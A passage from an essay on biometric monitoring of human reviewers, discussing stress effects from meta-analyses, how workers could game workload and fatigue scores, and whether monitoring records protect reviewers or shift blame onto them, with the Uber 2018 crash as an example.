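Research on electronic monitoring at work finds a small increase in stress and no clear gain in performance. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people and found more stress among monitored workers, but no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Another meta-analysis (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) put the correlation between monitoring and stress at 0.11, which means monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between people.

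Most of that research concerns the monitoring of computers, calls and output. I expect body sensors to cause at least as much stress, because employees can't easily control what the sensors pick up, but this is a guess. Even a small average effect matters here, because stress changes the same signals that are used to measure workload and fatigue.

The workload formula given earlier combines theta, heart rate and the heart rate variability measure RMSSD. Suppose the engineer's theta is at +1, her heart rate at +1 and her RMSSD at −0.5, measured in standard deviations from her baseline. Her score is 0.68. She knows that the company reassigns her work at 0.8, and she sees on her screen that she is getting close. If worry raises her heart rate by one standard deviation and lowers her RMSSD by one, her score rises to 0.85, even though the requests are no harder.

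A fatigue monitor would probably err in the opposite direction. Worry raises heart rate and lowers RMSSD, whereas Matuz and colleagues' students showed the reverse as they tired. Worry could therefore make an exhausted reviewer look fresh. Hiding the score from her might reduce this effect, but then she couldn't use it to decide when to take a break.

A baseline recorded during normal monitored work would correct for constant stress but not for stress that comes and goes, such as stress before a pay review.

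### What people do when a score affects their pay

Once a score affects pay or shifts, people have a reason to improve the score itself. There is little direct evidence of how workers do this with body signals, but they have manipulated simpler measures. In 2024 the bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity. The EDPS says that staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, processed notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

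Body signals are only slightly harder to fake than typing. The engineer could lower her workload score without getting any better at catching bad requests. She could breathe slowly and deeply before each check, run up the stairs just before the baseline recording so that her later heart rate looks low by comparison, or leave the difficult requests for a colleague.

Some adaptation to monitoring would be welcome. An engineer who goes to bed earlier because of the monitor may well check better the next day. To tell whether reviewing had improved, a company could compare the share of planted errors that reviewers caught before and after it introduced the monitor. If fatigue scores improved but catch rates didn't, reviewers would probably have learned to get better scores without reviewing any better.

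Monitoring may also make people feel less responsible. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) found that monitored employees were more likely to break rules than unmonitored ones, and linked this to a weaker sense of responsibility for their own conduct. The research didn't involve body sensors or AI review. Still, a reviewer whose monitor shows that she is fit to work might start to rely on that reading instead of her own doubts.

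### Protection or blame

Monitoring could protect reviewers, because people, like Watterson and Chui's pharmacists, often notice their fatigue only after work. A warning at three o'clock would give the engineer a reason to stop that doesn't require her to admit weakness to her manager. Team-wide scores could also show that the afternoon shift is too long, which would make it harder for the company to claim it didn't know.

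But the company could use the same record against her. If the monitor marked her as fit at 3:40, the company could say she had no excuse for approving the theft of the passwords. If it flagged her and she carried on, the company could blame her for ignoring the warning, even if stopping would have cost her an hour's pay. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system.

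A fatal accident in 2018 supports both sides. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while, according to investigators, the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS notes that Uber's system did too little to detect and prevent such distraction, so a live warning might have helped. But the car had a camera facing the driver, and its footage became evidence of where she had been looking. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

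Much therefore depends on who sees the score and what it triggers. A drowsiness warning that only the engineer sees, followed by a paid break, would protect her with little risk of blame, but it would give her company no evidence about her approvals. To use the score as evidence, the company would have to store it and link it to individual decisions, and that record could be used against her. If the monitor were as inaccurate as the one in the earlier calculation, neither a "fit" label nor a flag would justify disciplining anyone.
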